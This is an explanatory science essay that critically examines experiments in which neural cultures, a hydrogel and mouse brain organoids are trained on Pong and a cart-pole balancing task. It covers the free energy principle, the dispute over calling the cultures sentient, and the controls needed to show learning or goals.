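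*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared human and mouse cultures with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error. The researchers gave each algorithm 70 rallies because a culture plays about 69 in a session. The cultures achieved more hits per rally and improved more than the algorithms did. When the algorithms were trained for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. Seventy rallies is very little training for such algorithms, so the cultures' early lead mainly confirms that they change quickly. The human cultures improved by the largest percentage over their own first five minutes, but their low start inflates that percentage.

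The cultures might have improved without learning to follow the ball. A culture whose two motor regions fire very unevenly pushes the paddle to one edge, and Kagan and colleagues found that strongly lopsided cultures did no better than controls. If stimulation evened out the two regions, the paddle would get stuck less often and hit more balls, even if its movements were unrelated to the ball's position. The team has some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since the cultures with more long rallies also missed fewer serves, which would be unexpected if the paddle were stuck in a corner. A more direct test would check whether the paddle's movements came to depend more closely on the ball's position during the session.

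The improvement was strong within a session, but the team did not find robust improvement from one day to the next, and wrote that the cultures "appeared to relearn associations with each new session." This doesn't rule out learning, since a person with severe amnesia can learn the layout of a room in the morning and have to learn it again the next day. But it weakens the claim that the game left a lasting change in the cultures' connections, because a temporary shift in how readily neurons fire would also produce a rise within each session and no progress across days. Even a faint memory should have made relearning quicker or raised scores on later days. Kagan and colleagues reply that cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. That may be right, and it would explain the absence of lasting learning, but it is not evidence that the cultures learned in the short term.

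Average scores can also hide cultures that did not improve. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* analyses DishBrain recordings to find how successful and unsuccessful learning differ. Habibollahi's and Khajehnejad's teams both included researchers at Cortical Labs and used DishBrain, so their studies are not independent replications.

### What the feedback contributed

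A second experiment tested whether the cultures needed the feedback. Human and mouse cultures played under three conditions, with three sessions a day for three days and 486 sessions in total. In the Stimulus condition they received the usual predictable pulses after a hit and unpredictable pulses after a miss. In the Silent condition they received no pulses after a hit, and a miss was followed by a period without any stimulation, after which the ball restarted in a random direction. In the No-feedback condition a miss had no consequence, because the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued.

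The team scored each culture against its own performance at rest. Rally length increased over the session only in the Stimulus condition. In the last 15 minutes, Stimulus cultures did best, Silent cultures came next and No-feedback cultures came last. The signals about the ball were therefore not enough to produce improvement. Habibollahi and colleagues found that these signals moved cultures closer to a critical state, with or without feedback. In this state, each active neuron triggers about one more on average, so activity neither dies out nor grows uncontrollably. The cultures without feedback still did not play significantly better than cultures at rest, so neural activity can reorganise markedly without improving performance.

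The No-feedback condition, which Kagan and colleagues call an open loop, may not quite have been one. If the pulses encoded the ball's position relative to the paddle, as their methods section describes, moving the paddle would still have changed the input. The condition certainly removed the special consequence of a hit or a miss.

The experiment doesn't show that unpredictable feedback made the cultures play better. Replacing random pulses with silence also changes the amount of stimulation, and random pulses at double voltage may affect neurons simply because they are strong. In the recordings that Habibollahi and colleagues analysed, Stimulus cultures averaged 0.90 hits per miss and Silent cultures 0.87, a difference well within the margin of error, while No-feedback cultures averaged 0.79. So over a whole session, most of the advantage over No-feedback cultures appeared even when a miss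 led only to a pause and a restart.

In a further condition, one culture could receive a recording of another's feedback, so that the pulses had nothing to do with its own hits and misses. If it improved anyway, the connection between its actions and the feedback would not be the cause. The experimenters could also reverse the rule and deliver the random pulses after hits. If cultures learn to avoid unpredictable input, they should then get worse at Pong.

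### Surprise and free energy

Like the digit experiment, DishBrain uses feedback based on the free energy principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper, developed this principle. According to it, any self-organising system that remains distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it had a statistical model of what causes its input, and tends to keep that input close to the model's predictions.

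Call the input *o* and its hidden cause *s*. The model gives a probability *p*(*o*, *s*) to each combination of the two. The surprise of an input is −ln *p*(*o*), which is large when the model makes that input improbable. This is a technical quantity, and it doesn't require anyone to feel surprised. Working it out directly can be very hard, because *p*(*o*) is a sum over every possible cause. The system instead has a working estimate of the causes, *q*(*s*), and its variational free energy is:

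$$F=\sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}$$

Since *p*(*o*, *s*) equals *p*(*s*|*o*) multiplied by *p*(*o*), one can split the formula into two parts:

$$F=-\ln p(o)+\sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s\mid o)}\;\ge\;-\ln p(o)$$

The sum on the right measures how far the estimate is from the best estimate given the input, and it is never negative. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

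An example with invented numbers shows the two ways of lowering free energy. Suppose the system's model gives a probability of 0.8 that the ball is in play and 0.2 that it is lost. Irregular pulses arrive with probability 0.1 if the ball is in play and 0.9 if it is lost, so their overall probability is 0.26 and their surprise is 1.35. If irregular pulses arrive and the system keeps its estimate that the ball is in play at 0.8, its free energy is 1.86. Lowering that estimate to about 0.31 reduces free energy to 1.35, and the system can reduce it further only by getting different input. Regular pulses have a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of only 0.30, so the system should act in ways that keep the ball in play.

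The second method, changing the input by acting, is called active inference. The theory predicts that a culture will learn to hit the ball if misses lead to input it cannot predict.

Nobody knows what model a culture has, if it has one, so nobody can calculate its free energy. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the culture's own firing as a stand-in. If a neuron or group of neurons fires in a given time slot with probability *p*, the entropy is:

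$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is zero when firing is certain or impossible, and greatest when the chance of firing is one half. As the team predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses.

The Silent condition fits less well. After a miss, entropy per spike rose more with silence than with random pulses. If entropy tracks surprise and cultures learn to avoid surprise, silence should have trained them at least as well, but Silent cultures did worse. The measure may account for part of the rise, because when *p* is small, entropy per spike is larger if the cells fire less, as they might when all stimulation stops. The paper's explanation is that a culture's internal entropy need not match the unpredictability of its input, and that silence is still followed by a ball moving in a random direction. That is reasonable, but it means internal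 entropy is a poor measure of surprise. Kagan and colleagues describe their results on this point as supportive but not conclusive.

They also mention a simpler mechanism that needs no model or prediction. Fast, regular stimulation can strengthen the connections between neurons, so pulses after a hit might stabilise the connections that had just been active. Random pulses after a miss might disrupt them. Over many rallies, connections that happened to produce hits would survive more often. The team regards this as a possible mechanism behind the free energy account, but it would work equally well if that account were false.

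### From avoiding surprise to having a goal

Even if the theory is right and the cultures act to reduce surprise, hitting the ball is at most a means to regular input. The experimenters decided that misses would bring random pulses. If they had attached the random pulses to hits instead, then on the same theory the cultures would have learned to dodge the ball. The phrase "externally defined goal-directed behavior" in the paper's conclusion is accurate in that the experimenters chose the game.

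But the culture could have a goal of its own even if experimenters control the rule. An experimenter also decides that pressing a lever will bring a rat food, and the rat still wants the food. The comparison suggests that if the culture has a goal, it is regular input rather than success at Pong. It leaves open whether regular input matters to a culture in anything like the way food matters to a rat.

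Nothing in the results suggests that a culture needs regular pulses to live, as a rat needs food. In early tests, cultures survived an hour of stimulation at up to 3,000 millivolts, twenty times the voltage that follows a miss. They did not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half, which the team attributed to heat and evaporation. Heat and drying out are therefore plausibly bad for the cells, but playing well does not prevent them.

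An experimenter could adapt the psychologists' test for goal-directed action by sating a culture with regular stimulation before the game. If its performance then dropped, and fatigue couldn't explain the drop, regular stimulation would look more like something the culture values. The published DishBrain experiments do not include this test.

The free energy principle can't settle the matter either, because it covers far too much. Kagan and colleagues describe it as applying to any self-organising system that is separate from its environment, at every scale. On that view, a single skin cell minimises free energy too. A tendency that skin cells share with rats cannot tell us which systems have goals in the way that rats do. (Another group later reported that a hydrogel, a material that isn't alive at all, also improved at Pong.)

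DishBrain comes closer to minimal agency than the open-loop organoids. Its activity changes the input it receives, which under some conditions changes its activity further. By the criteria that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed, the missing element is a standard of the culture's own that success in the game helps it meet.

In Science in Public's press release *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, Kagan says the method "compels" neurons to modify their activity. The training rule does apply pressure from outside, but it doesn't specify which neurons should fire, or when, to bring the paddle to the ball. If the cultures did learn, that part of the solution came from their own plasticity. We can't say the same of the organoids in the Braille study.

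### The dispute over "sentience"

The title of the 2022 paper says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition they credit to Friston, Wiese and Hobson. This definition doesn't mention experience, and DishBrain qualifies if it learns at all.

*Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* describes other uses of the word "sentient". Some people apply it to anything that responds to external stimuli, including plants, while others reserve it for beings that can have positive and negative experiences. The second meaning matters most to moral status. A culture could respond adaptively to random pulses without experiencing anything unpleasant, so DishBrain's scores cannot show whether the pulses could cause suffering.

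Thirty researchers objected in a letter to the journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They defended what they described as a widespread negative reaction among scientists, and challenged the paper's central claim that a single layer of cortical neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". Their complaints included unsupported terms, overselling and the omission of relevant earlier research.

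Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They called the letter polemical and said they had meant "sentience" to be deflationary, to claim less than readers supposed. They pointed out that in the literature on free energy, "surprise" means self-information and a "belief" is a probability distribution, so "sentience" too can have a technical meaning. They had added an explicit definition during peer review. They admitted that their original paper's introduction left out some of the earlier studies, blamed lack of space, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

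Scientists may define their terms as they like, and the paper states its definition of "sentience" openly. But the word also appears in the title, where most readers saw it without the definition, and many will infer from it that a culture can feel. The ethics paper *Playing Brains* soon appeared with "Silicon Sentience" in its subtitle. "Surprise" is less risky because few people will infer from an equation that a neuron feels astonished. If "sentience" was not meant to imply feeling, "adaptive responsiveness" would have made the same claim with much less risk of misunderstanding.

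Kagan and colleagues' reply is weaker where it cites a sentiment analysis that found less than 9% of the response to their work to be negative. Balci's group had already acknowledged the favourable coverage, which does not show that the word was well chosen and may partly reflect the misunderstanding that worried the critics.

The word "intelligence" raises a similar problem. The reply cites a collection of at least 71 definitions and says that the paper's usage fits many of them. It is easy to fit some of so many definitions, and the result that the paddle hit the ball somewhat more often is more informative. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the work was "super cool", but that these were simple circuit responses and not the intelligence in a dish seen in science fiction.

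The claim to be first is also open to question. The 2022 paper presents DishBrain as the first demonstration of such adaptive behaviour in a dish for a goal-directed task, but it cites a 2008 study by Bakkum, Chao and Potter with "goal-directed learning task" in the title. In a later review, Kagan and colleagues argue that the earlier attempts were not robust or detailed enough to establish goal-directed learning. They may be right, but DishBrain's results could also be more robust. Its cultures gained a few percentage points in a session and showed no reliable progress from day to day.

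## A hydrogel that improved at Pong

The human and mouse neurons in DishBrain got slightly better at Pong, but so did a material with no cells in it. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-filled polymer gel to a simplified version of the game, and its rallies grew longer over about half an hour. Because a gel with no neurons or metabolism can improve at the game, a rising score is weaker evidence about neural tissue than it first appears.

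### How the gel keeps a trace of past stimulation

The gel is polyacrylamide, a mesh of long polymer chains that the researchers soak in weak salt water. Charged particles called ions can move through it. When a pair of electrodes applies an electric field, ions drift toward the electrodes and drag water with them, so the gel swells there. Strong and colleagues describe the flow with a simplified form of Fick's law of diffusion:

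$$J=\frac{D}{RT}\,\frac{du}{dx} \qquad u=u_e+u_c+u_p$$

Here *J* is the flow of ions, *D* is how readily they diffuse, *R* is the gas constant, *T* is temperature, and *u* is the free energy of the ions at position *x*. The term *u<sub>e</sub>* comes from the applied field, which pulls the ions together. The other two terms come from their growing concentration and charge, which push them apart. The ions stop moving when the pull and push balance.

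Ions gather fairly quickly while the field is on, but take much longer to spread out again once it is off. When a second burst of stimulation begins, they are still roughly where the first one left them. Each further burst moves them less because they are already crowded. The gel's response therefore depends on its history.

The team could measure this because a region with more ions conducts electricity better. They applied a constant 2 volts across a second pair of electrodes nearby, and the current between them was about 0.8 milliamps at rest. When a 20-volt field came on, the current jumped to 2 milliamps, then rose slowly to 2.4 as ions collected. It fell when the field went off. When the field came back on, the current immediately returned to its previous peak and kept rising.

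Strong and colleagues call this memory, meaning that past stimulation changes a later response. In that sense, memory foam has a memory too.

The paper also links the gel to the free energy principle, on the grounds that its ions move in ways that reduce free energy. But this is the free energy of physics and chemistry, which is an amount of energy. Free energy in the theory behind DishBrain is defined using a probabilistic model of what causes a system's input. Sugar dissolving in tea lowers free energy in the chemical sense without any such model.

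### The game and the gain

The software divides the court into six regions and assigns a pair of electrodes to each. When the ball enters a region, its electrodes apply 20 volts to the gel. Three sensors elsewhere in the gel measure the current, one each for the top, middle and bottom of the court. The software fits a parabola through the three readings and puts the paddle, which covers a third of the court's height, where the curve peaks.

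The paddle therefore goes to wherever the gel seems to conduct best, which tends to be near where the ball is or has recently been. Much of the gel's skill comes from this rule. The gel outplayed all the control set-ups from the start, before it had built up much memory, which Strong and colleagues credit to the rule. They also write that "the goal is provided to the hydrogel" through the rule.

The team ran 21 games but analysed only the first 2,000 seconds of each, because electrolysis gradually breaks the gel down. In the middle third of the court, the hit rate rose from 50% to 60% over 1,450 seconds. In the bottom third, it dipped to 79% and then reached 87% at 1,750 seconds. In the top third, the paddle hardly ever missed, probably because of a bias in how the team built the electrode rig. The average rally grew from 4.3 hits to 5.1 and peaked after about 29 minutes. The difference between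 early and late rallies has a p-value of 0.0004, but the test pools rallies from all the games, so it ignores how much the change varied from gel to gel.

A rally of 5.1 hits is more than five times the average for human and mouse cultures in DishBrain, but the difference is poor evidence that the gel is the better player. The gel's software puts the paddle at the edge of the court whenever the parabola is still rising there. This happened more than half the time when random currents replaced the gel's, and the ball reaches the top and bottom of the court more often than the middle.

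The gel received no feedback pulses like those that followed hits and misses in DishBrain. Its only input was the field that tracked the ball, which returned to the centre after a miss. DishBrain's cultures did not improve without the feedback pulses, so the two improvements probably had different causes. They also differed in speed, since Kagan and colleagues reported apparent learning within five minutes. The gel result therefore doesn't debunk DishBrain. The slow build-up of ions that can explain the gel's rising score can't explain a score that rises only with feedback, though some other passive change in the neurons might.

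Strong and colleagues claim "emergent memory" and adaptation. They compare the process to active inference and leave a proper comparison with neural learning to future work. Strong told Physics World (*Electro-active material 'learns' to play Pong*) that the team had shown memory and that the next step was to see whether the gel also learns. Others were less careful. The University of Reading's headline, *Hydrogel brain learns to play pong*, calls the gel a brain and credits it with learning. In their mouse-tissue study, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues also credit the gel with learning, but they sensibly treat this as a reason for better controls.

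### What the gel's controls rule out

The experiment had three controls. In the first, the team disconnected the stimulating electrodes, so the gel received no signal about the ball. In the second, they rearranged which electrodes represented which region of the court. The third was a simulation, based on recorded data, in which the sensors for the top, middle and bottom traded places. Rallies were far shorter in all three. Over time, they did not lengthen significantly in the two controls with real gels, and they got shorter in the simulation.

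Strong and colleagues conclude that the original gels improved because they received accurate information about the ball. The test with rearranged electrodes is decent evidence for this. The gels in that test still received strong fields throughout the game, so if a general drift in the currents had been enough to raise the score, it should have raised theirs too.

But the same control is evidence against learning. Rearranging the electrodes scrambles the signal without destroying it, because each region of the court still produces a consistent pattern of stimulation. A person whose game controls had been scrambled consistently would play badly at first and then improve, but the gel did not improve. Its ions still gathered near the active electrodes, and the software still translated their position using the old layout.

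The disconnected gels don't confirm that the closed loop matters, though the team also takes them as doing so. Disconnecting the electrodes removed all the stimulation, so the result may mean only that the gel needs some input, whether or not that input depends on what the paddle does. To test this, the researchers could give one gel the stimulation from another gel's game and then let the first gel control the paddle. If the gel merely accumulates a map of where the ball usually goes, it should do about as well as one that had been playing all along.

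### Learning from consequences

Psychologists call this a yoked control, and they have used it on nervous tissue with no connection to a brain. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes experiments in which researchers cut a rat's spinal cord and later rest the animal in a tube with its hind legs hanging. Whenever one leg straightens, a contact on the paw touches salt water and completes a circuit, and a shock to the shin muscle makes the leg bend. A second, yoked rat receives shocks at the same moments, regardless of its own leg's position. According to *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, the first rat comes to hold its leg bent for longer, and the yoked rat does not.

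Both rats received the same shocks, so the change must depend on the relation between the shocks and the position of the leg. A tissue experiment would need to show the same pattern. Cultures that control the game should improve more than yoked cultures that receive identical pulses, and should still do better when both groups later control the game. The experiment would need many pairs, because two cultures with different wiring may react differently to the same pulses.

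Even a clear result here would not show what goal the tissue has, if it has one. *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* describes the rats as learning to reduce their exposure to the shock, which suggests that the leg stays bent to avoid it. But *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* reports that the start of the shock, not its end, reinforced the change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leg is trying to escape.

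The spinal experiments also test retention. When researchers later give all the rats control over the shocks, those that had control before learn faster than rats that had never been shocked, while the yoked rats fail to learn at all. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that this deficit lasts more than 24 hours. The equivalent for tissue would be a culture that performs better at the start of the next day, or relearns faster, than a yoked culture. The yoked comparison is essential because simple materials can also store a past state. The gel's current, for example, returned to its earlier level after a pause.

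A lasting change in tissue may also result from learning that happened elsewhere. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes animals that received food when a spinal reflex grew stronger. The reflex stayed stronger even after researchers cut the spinal cord, but according to the review, the brain had learned the relation between reflex and food, and the cord had only stored the result. In a hybrid system, an algorithm could do the learning while the tissue only stores the result.

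Reversing a task tests whether a learner can adapt when the rules change. *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* trained rats to press two levers for two different foods, swapped the foods for five days, and then tested whether the rats' choices matched the new arrangement. In Pong, the experimenter could make the activity that used to move the paddle up move it down. A culture that learns from consequences should get worse at once and then recover. The decoder has to stay fixed after the reversal, because otherwise the recovery might come from the software. The gel failed a similar test in the experiment with rearranged electrodes.

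### Goals and habits

An animal can learn from consequences and still press a lever only out of habit. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour using two experiments that distinguish it from habit.

One of them breaks the link between action and outcome. A simple measure of the link is:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{action})-P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{no action})$$

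Suppose a rat gets a food pellet after 10% of lever presses and never otherwise, so Δ*P* is 0.1. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets just as often when the rat doesn't press. A pellet still follows 10% of presses, but Δ*P* is now zero, and a rat that keeps track of what its pressing achieves will press less.

An experimenter could test whether a culture keeps track of outcomes by delivering the predictable pulses as often after misses as after hits. If the culture does keep track, its score should fall. But the score might also fall in a culture that doesn't, if the pulses merely strengthen recently active connections. Pulses after misses would then strengthen the wrong ones.

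The other experiment changes the value of the outcome. In an early version by Adams, which *Investigating habits* describes, animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and returned the animals to the lever. Moderately trained animals pressed less. Nothing bad had ever followed a press, so they seem to have combined their knowledge of what the lever produces with the reward's new value to them. The lever produced nothing during the test. This matters because, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, an animal that still received the reward could learn afresh that pressing has become a bad idea.

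A gentler method is to let the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to consume either the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing or a different flavour. Mice with limited training then pressed less if they had been given the flavour they had earned. They had consumed similar amounts of both flavours, so fullness alone does not explain the difference.

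It is hard to see how to run this test on neural tissue, which has no known needs that playing well could meet. Sating a culture with predictable pulses assumes that the pulses have value for the culture, which is much of what the test is meant to establish. There is also no independent check that the sating worked. An experimenter can see a mouse turn away from food, but there is no agreed sign that a culture is refusing a pulse.

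The two flavours at least suggest a way to rule out fatigue. An experimenter could train a culture to earn two patterns of pulses with two different responses, expose it heavily to one of the patterns, and then test both responses without feedback. If only the response that had earned that pattern weakened, general fatigue could not explain it. Both patterns should go through the same electrodes, because otherwise local fatigue might explain the difference. The skill would also have to last at least a few minutes without feedback for the test to work.

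A negative result, in which the culture played on as before, would mean little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that when researchers fail to devalue an outcome properly, they mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Turner and Balleine (2023) write in *Stimulus control of habits* that the field has no established test that positively identifies a habit. The culture might have a habit or no goal at all, or the flooding might not have changed the value of anything.

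### Is the gel a minimal agent?

One can argue that because the gel got better at Pong and is plainly not an agent, getting better at Pong is too weak a sign of agency. Or one can accept the improvement as a sign of agency and conclude that minimal agency is more widespread than people thought.

The second view has some support in research on "basal" cognition, which looks for the simplest conditions under which cognitive abilities arise. *Cognition without neurons* (2025) describes this research and cites evidence of anticipation in microbes, plants and even networks of genes. If a bacterium can be a minimal agent, it would be arbitrary to insist on neurons. The fact that the gel is lifeless doesn't settle the matter either, since the same paper mentions work on self-sustaining patterns in the Game of Life, a computer grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.

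But unlike the gel, those patterns sustain themselves. Minimal agency also requires a system to have its own standard, and the gel's standard is in the software that places the paddle. A looser definition that counted anything settling into a state of lower free energy would include the gel, but it would also include sugar dissolving in tea. The view that agency is widespread may well be right about bacteria and plants. The gel doesn't support that view, because the field that lets it play also destroys it, whether or not the paddle hits the ball.

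The reductio is more convincing, but it only undermines the score as evidence of agency. It is no evidence that neurons in a dish lack agency, since they might improve for quite different reasons than the gel does. The spinal experiments give some reason to expect this, because rat nervous tissue without a brain passed a yoked control that no one has reported a gel passing.

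## Organoids coached to balance a pole

DishBrain's training rule was fixed, but researchers at UC Santa Cruz trained brain organoids with an adaptive coach. They grew the organoids from mouse stem cells and connected them to a simulated cart with a pole that the organoids had to keep upright. The team found that coached organoids balanced the pole better than organoids that received random signals or none. Robbins and colleagues released the study as a preprint in December 2024, and *Cell Reports* published it in 2026.

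The coach stimulates the tissue only between attempts. While the pole is up, the organoid's firing alone determines which way the cart moves. The improvement had disappeared after a 45-minute rest.

### Choosing signals by their results

The approach goes back to Steve Potter's group at Caltech and later Georgia Tech. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, the group introduced the "animat", a simulated animal controlled by a neural culture. The software sends information about the animal's circumstances back to the culture as electrical pulses.

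Training an animat is difficult because every culture wires itself differently, so nobody can predict how a given pattern of pulses will affect it. The group therefore tried many patterns and favoured those after which behaviour improved. It published two easily confused papers on this in 2008. Bakkum, Chao and Potter worked with a living network of cortical neurons. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (Chao, Bakkum and Potter, 2008) used a computer simulation of 1,000 neurons, so its results are about a model of tissue.

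The simulated network had to move its animat to the middle of a circle and keep it there. Every five seconds, the software signalled to the network which quarter of the circle the animat was in, then moved the animat according to where in the network the response was strongest. If the animat moved outward, the network received a training pattern of repeated pulses at two electrodes. Each quarter had its own pool of 660 patterns, all equally likely at first. The software added a copy of a pattern to the pool when the animat did better after it, and removed a copy when the animat did worse.

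Chao and colleagues found that the network learned only if it had a variety of patterns and the software chose among them based on results. They also found that networks with different connection strengths could learn the same behaviour. If the same is true of living tissue, researchers can't specify in advance which connections to change, so a coach that works by trial and error is a sensible substitute.

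Robbins and colleagues applied the idea to organoids. They cite the living-network study's observation that different patterns succeed at different times, which is a reason to keep adjusting the choice of pattern.

### From the pole's angle to a push

The pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Engineers use this problem as a benchmark because the upright position is unstable, so even a brief lapse in control is enough for the pole to fall. Balancing requires a long series of correct responses, rather than the single one needed to recognise a digit. The team removed the usual limit on how far the cart may travel, so an attempt fails only if the pole leans more than 16 degrees.

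Each organoid starts as about 3,000 cells and goes onto the multielectrode array at 25 days. The software records its spontaneous activity and looks for "units", sources of spikes that are probably single neurons, though an electrode may pick up more than one. It then stimulates each unit 50 times and measures how often every other unit responds:

$$C_1(i,j)=\frac{\text{pulses to } i \text{ that a spike at } j \text{ follows within 10 ms}}{50}$$

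A value of 0.8 means unit *j* fired promptly after 40 of the 50 pulses to unit *i*, which suggests a fairly direct pathway between them. The experimenters use these measurements to choose two input units and two output units by hand. They prefer pairs with a strong direct connection and avoid inputs that tend to set off bursts across the whole organoid. They also choose a separate pool of training units.

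The encoder turns the pole's angle *θ* into a pulse rate for each input unit:

$$f_1=\left[7\,(0.15-\sin\theta)\right]^2 \qquad f_2=\left[7\,(0.15+\sin\theta)\right]^2$$

(In the preprint, the 7 is outside the square, but that would give rates a seventh of those reported, so this is presumably the intended form.) When the pole is vertical, both units receive about 1.1 pulses per second. At 16 degrees, one receives about 0.8 and the other about 8.9. The encoder sends no separate signal for how fast the pole is falling.

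To decode the response, the software counts each output unit's spikes over 200 or 300 milliseconds and blends the count *c* with the previous value:

$$r_t=0.2\,r_{t-1}+0.8\,c_t$$

The force on the cart is 10 newtons times the difference between the two output units' values, up to 10 newtons in either direction. If both units have been silent and one of them fires once, the push is 8 newtons. If it fires twice, the push reaches the maximum. The simulation then calculates the pole's new position, the encoder updates the pulse rates, and the loop repeats until the pole falls. The researchers call each attempt an episode. They typically ran episodes for 15 minutes, which they call a cycle, and then let the organoid rest for 45 minutes.

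An organoid may be able to do some of this before training. Suppose the input unit that fires most when the pole leans right happens to excite the output unit that pushes the cart right. The organoid then has a crude balancing reflex because of how it grew and which units the experimenters picked.

### How the coach picks a signal

The software sends no training signal while the pole is up. When an episode ends, it compares the average duration of the last 5 episodes with that of the last 20, and sends a signal only if the recent average is lower. For example, an organoid that has averaged 14 seconds over the last 20 episodes gets a signal if its average over the last 5 is 12 seconds, but not if it is 16.

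The coach's signal lasts 300 milliseconds. It stimulates two training units in quick succession and repeats the pair at a rate of ten per second. To decide which units to use, the coach keeps a value *V* for each option *i* and updates it after every episode:

$$V_{i,t+1}=V_{i,t}+0.3\,(R_t-V_{i,t})\,E_{i,t}$$

$$E_{i,t}=0.3\,E_{i,t-1}+\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the coach used } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

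Here *R* is how long the organoid balanced the pole. *E* is an eligibility trace, a fading record of how recently the coach used each signal. It lets later episodes raise or lower a signal's value, with less effect each time. The coach chooses a signal with probability equal to its value divided by the sum of all the values, and no value may fall below 10.

Suppose there are three possible signals, A, B and C, which all start at the minimum of 10. The durations below are invented.

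| Episode | Signal before it | Time balanced (s) | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 13.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | B | 30 | 14.53 | 16.00 | 10.00 |
| 3 | None | 12 | 14.46 | 15.64 | 10.00 |
| 4 | C | 10 | 14.43 | 15.49 | 10.00 |

In episode 1, A has a trace of 1, so its value rises by 0.3 × (20 − 10), which is 3. In episode 2, B has a trace of 1, and its value rises by 6. A's trace has dropped to 0.3, so its value rises by only 0.3 × (30 − 13) × 0.3, or 1.53. The organoid has now improved, so no signal precedes episode 3. That episode is short, and both values fall slightly. C precedes a very short episode and stays at the minimum. If the organoid needs another signal, the coach will choose B with a probability of 39%, A with 36% and C with 25%.

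The coaching algorithm has no information about the pole's angle, the forces or the direction of the fall. In UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, Robbins compares it to a coach who says "you're doing it wrong, tweak it a little bit in this way." The algorithm does react to poor performance, but it can't signal a specific correction as such a coach would, because it draws on the same list of values whether the pole fell to the left or to the right. The simulated network of 2008, by contrast, had a separate pool of patterns for each quarter of the circle.

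The coach also can't distinguish a signal that helped from one that happened to come before a good episode. In the example, B became the favourite because of one 30-second episode, which might have been luck. Luck should average out over many episodes, but slower changes may not. Robbins and colleagues found that performance rose and fell over periods of several hours, and any signal the coach used during a good period would have gained value.

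The signals are also hard to judge because they arrive only after a dip in performance, and performance tends to recover somewhat after a dip even without them. Robbins and colleagues added up the changes in balancing time that followed each pair of pulses and found that some totals exceeded the range of a random walk. But a random walk has no tendency to recover after a dip, so the totals could exceed its range even if the signals had no effect. The comparison between organoids with and without a coach is better evidence.

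### The success rates

The preprint covers 16 mouse organoids, 38 experiments and over 125 hours of recordings. In some experiments, the team switched conditions between cycles, so an organoid might get no training signals in the first cycle, random ones in the second and coached ones in the third. In the others, the coach was active in every cycle.

To decide whether an organoid was balancing the pole well, the researchers first simulated controllers that pushed the cart at random. They derived a threshold of 20.5 seconds from the top 1% of the best random controller's results. They call a cycle proficient if its 90th-percentile episode lasts longer than this threshold, so roughly one attempt in ten has to beat it.

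| Training signal | Type of session | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alternating | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | Alternating | 68 | 4.4% |
| Coached | Alternating | 92 | 22.8% |
| Coached | Coached throughout | 141 | 45.4% |

These rates work out to about 3 proficient cycles with no signal, 3 with random signals, 21 with the coach in alternating sessions, and 64 with the coach throughout.

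The published figures are nearly the same as the preprint's. ScienceAlert's *scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* gives 2.3% without signals, 4.4% with random signals and 46% with continuous coaching. The data that Robbins and colleagues deposited with the paper cover 432 cycles, the same total as the preprint's four groups, but from 19 organoids rather than 16. The preprint's discussion also gives the continuous coaching rate as 45.1%, which no whole number of cycles out of 141 would produce. One more proficient cycle would raise the preprint's 45.4% to 46.1%, so the small increase between the two versions may not be meaningful.

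The university's announcement compares a "winning" rate of 4.5% for random training with 46% for adaptive training. The 46% is the share of 15-minute cycles in which about a tenth of attempts went well, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of session. The 4.5% comes from alternating sessions, and the 46% from sessions in which the coach was always active. Within the alternating sessions, the rates were 4.4% and 22.8%, about a fivefold difference rather than the tenfold one the announcement implies. The University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*, a page about the patent-pending technique, is clearer because it lists the alternating rates separately from the rate for continuous coaching.

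The rest of the gap can't be attributed to better signals, because the team ran no continuous sessions with random signals. More cycles in a row would give the coach more results to learn from, but might also give the organoid more practice or more time in a favourable state. The choice of organoids could matter too. If the longest sessions went to organoids already doing well, those organoids would contribute many proficient cycles.

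Even the fivefold difference doesn't isolate the effect of choosing signals well, because the random signals stimulated five units and the coached ones only two. Robbins and colleagues had a reasonable basis for each choice taken separately. They used five to match earlier studies and two because a pair is a more basic signal. But pulses to five units might disturb a useful pattern of activity more than pulses to two, in which case any two units might have done better than five. A condition with randomly chosen pairs would test this.

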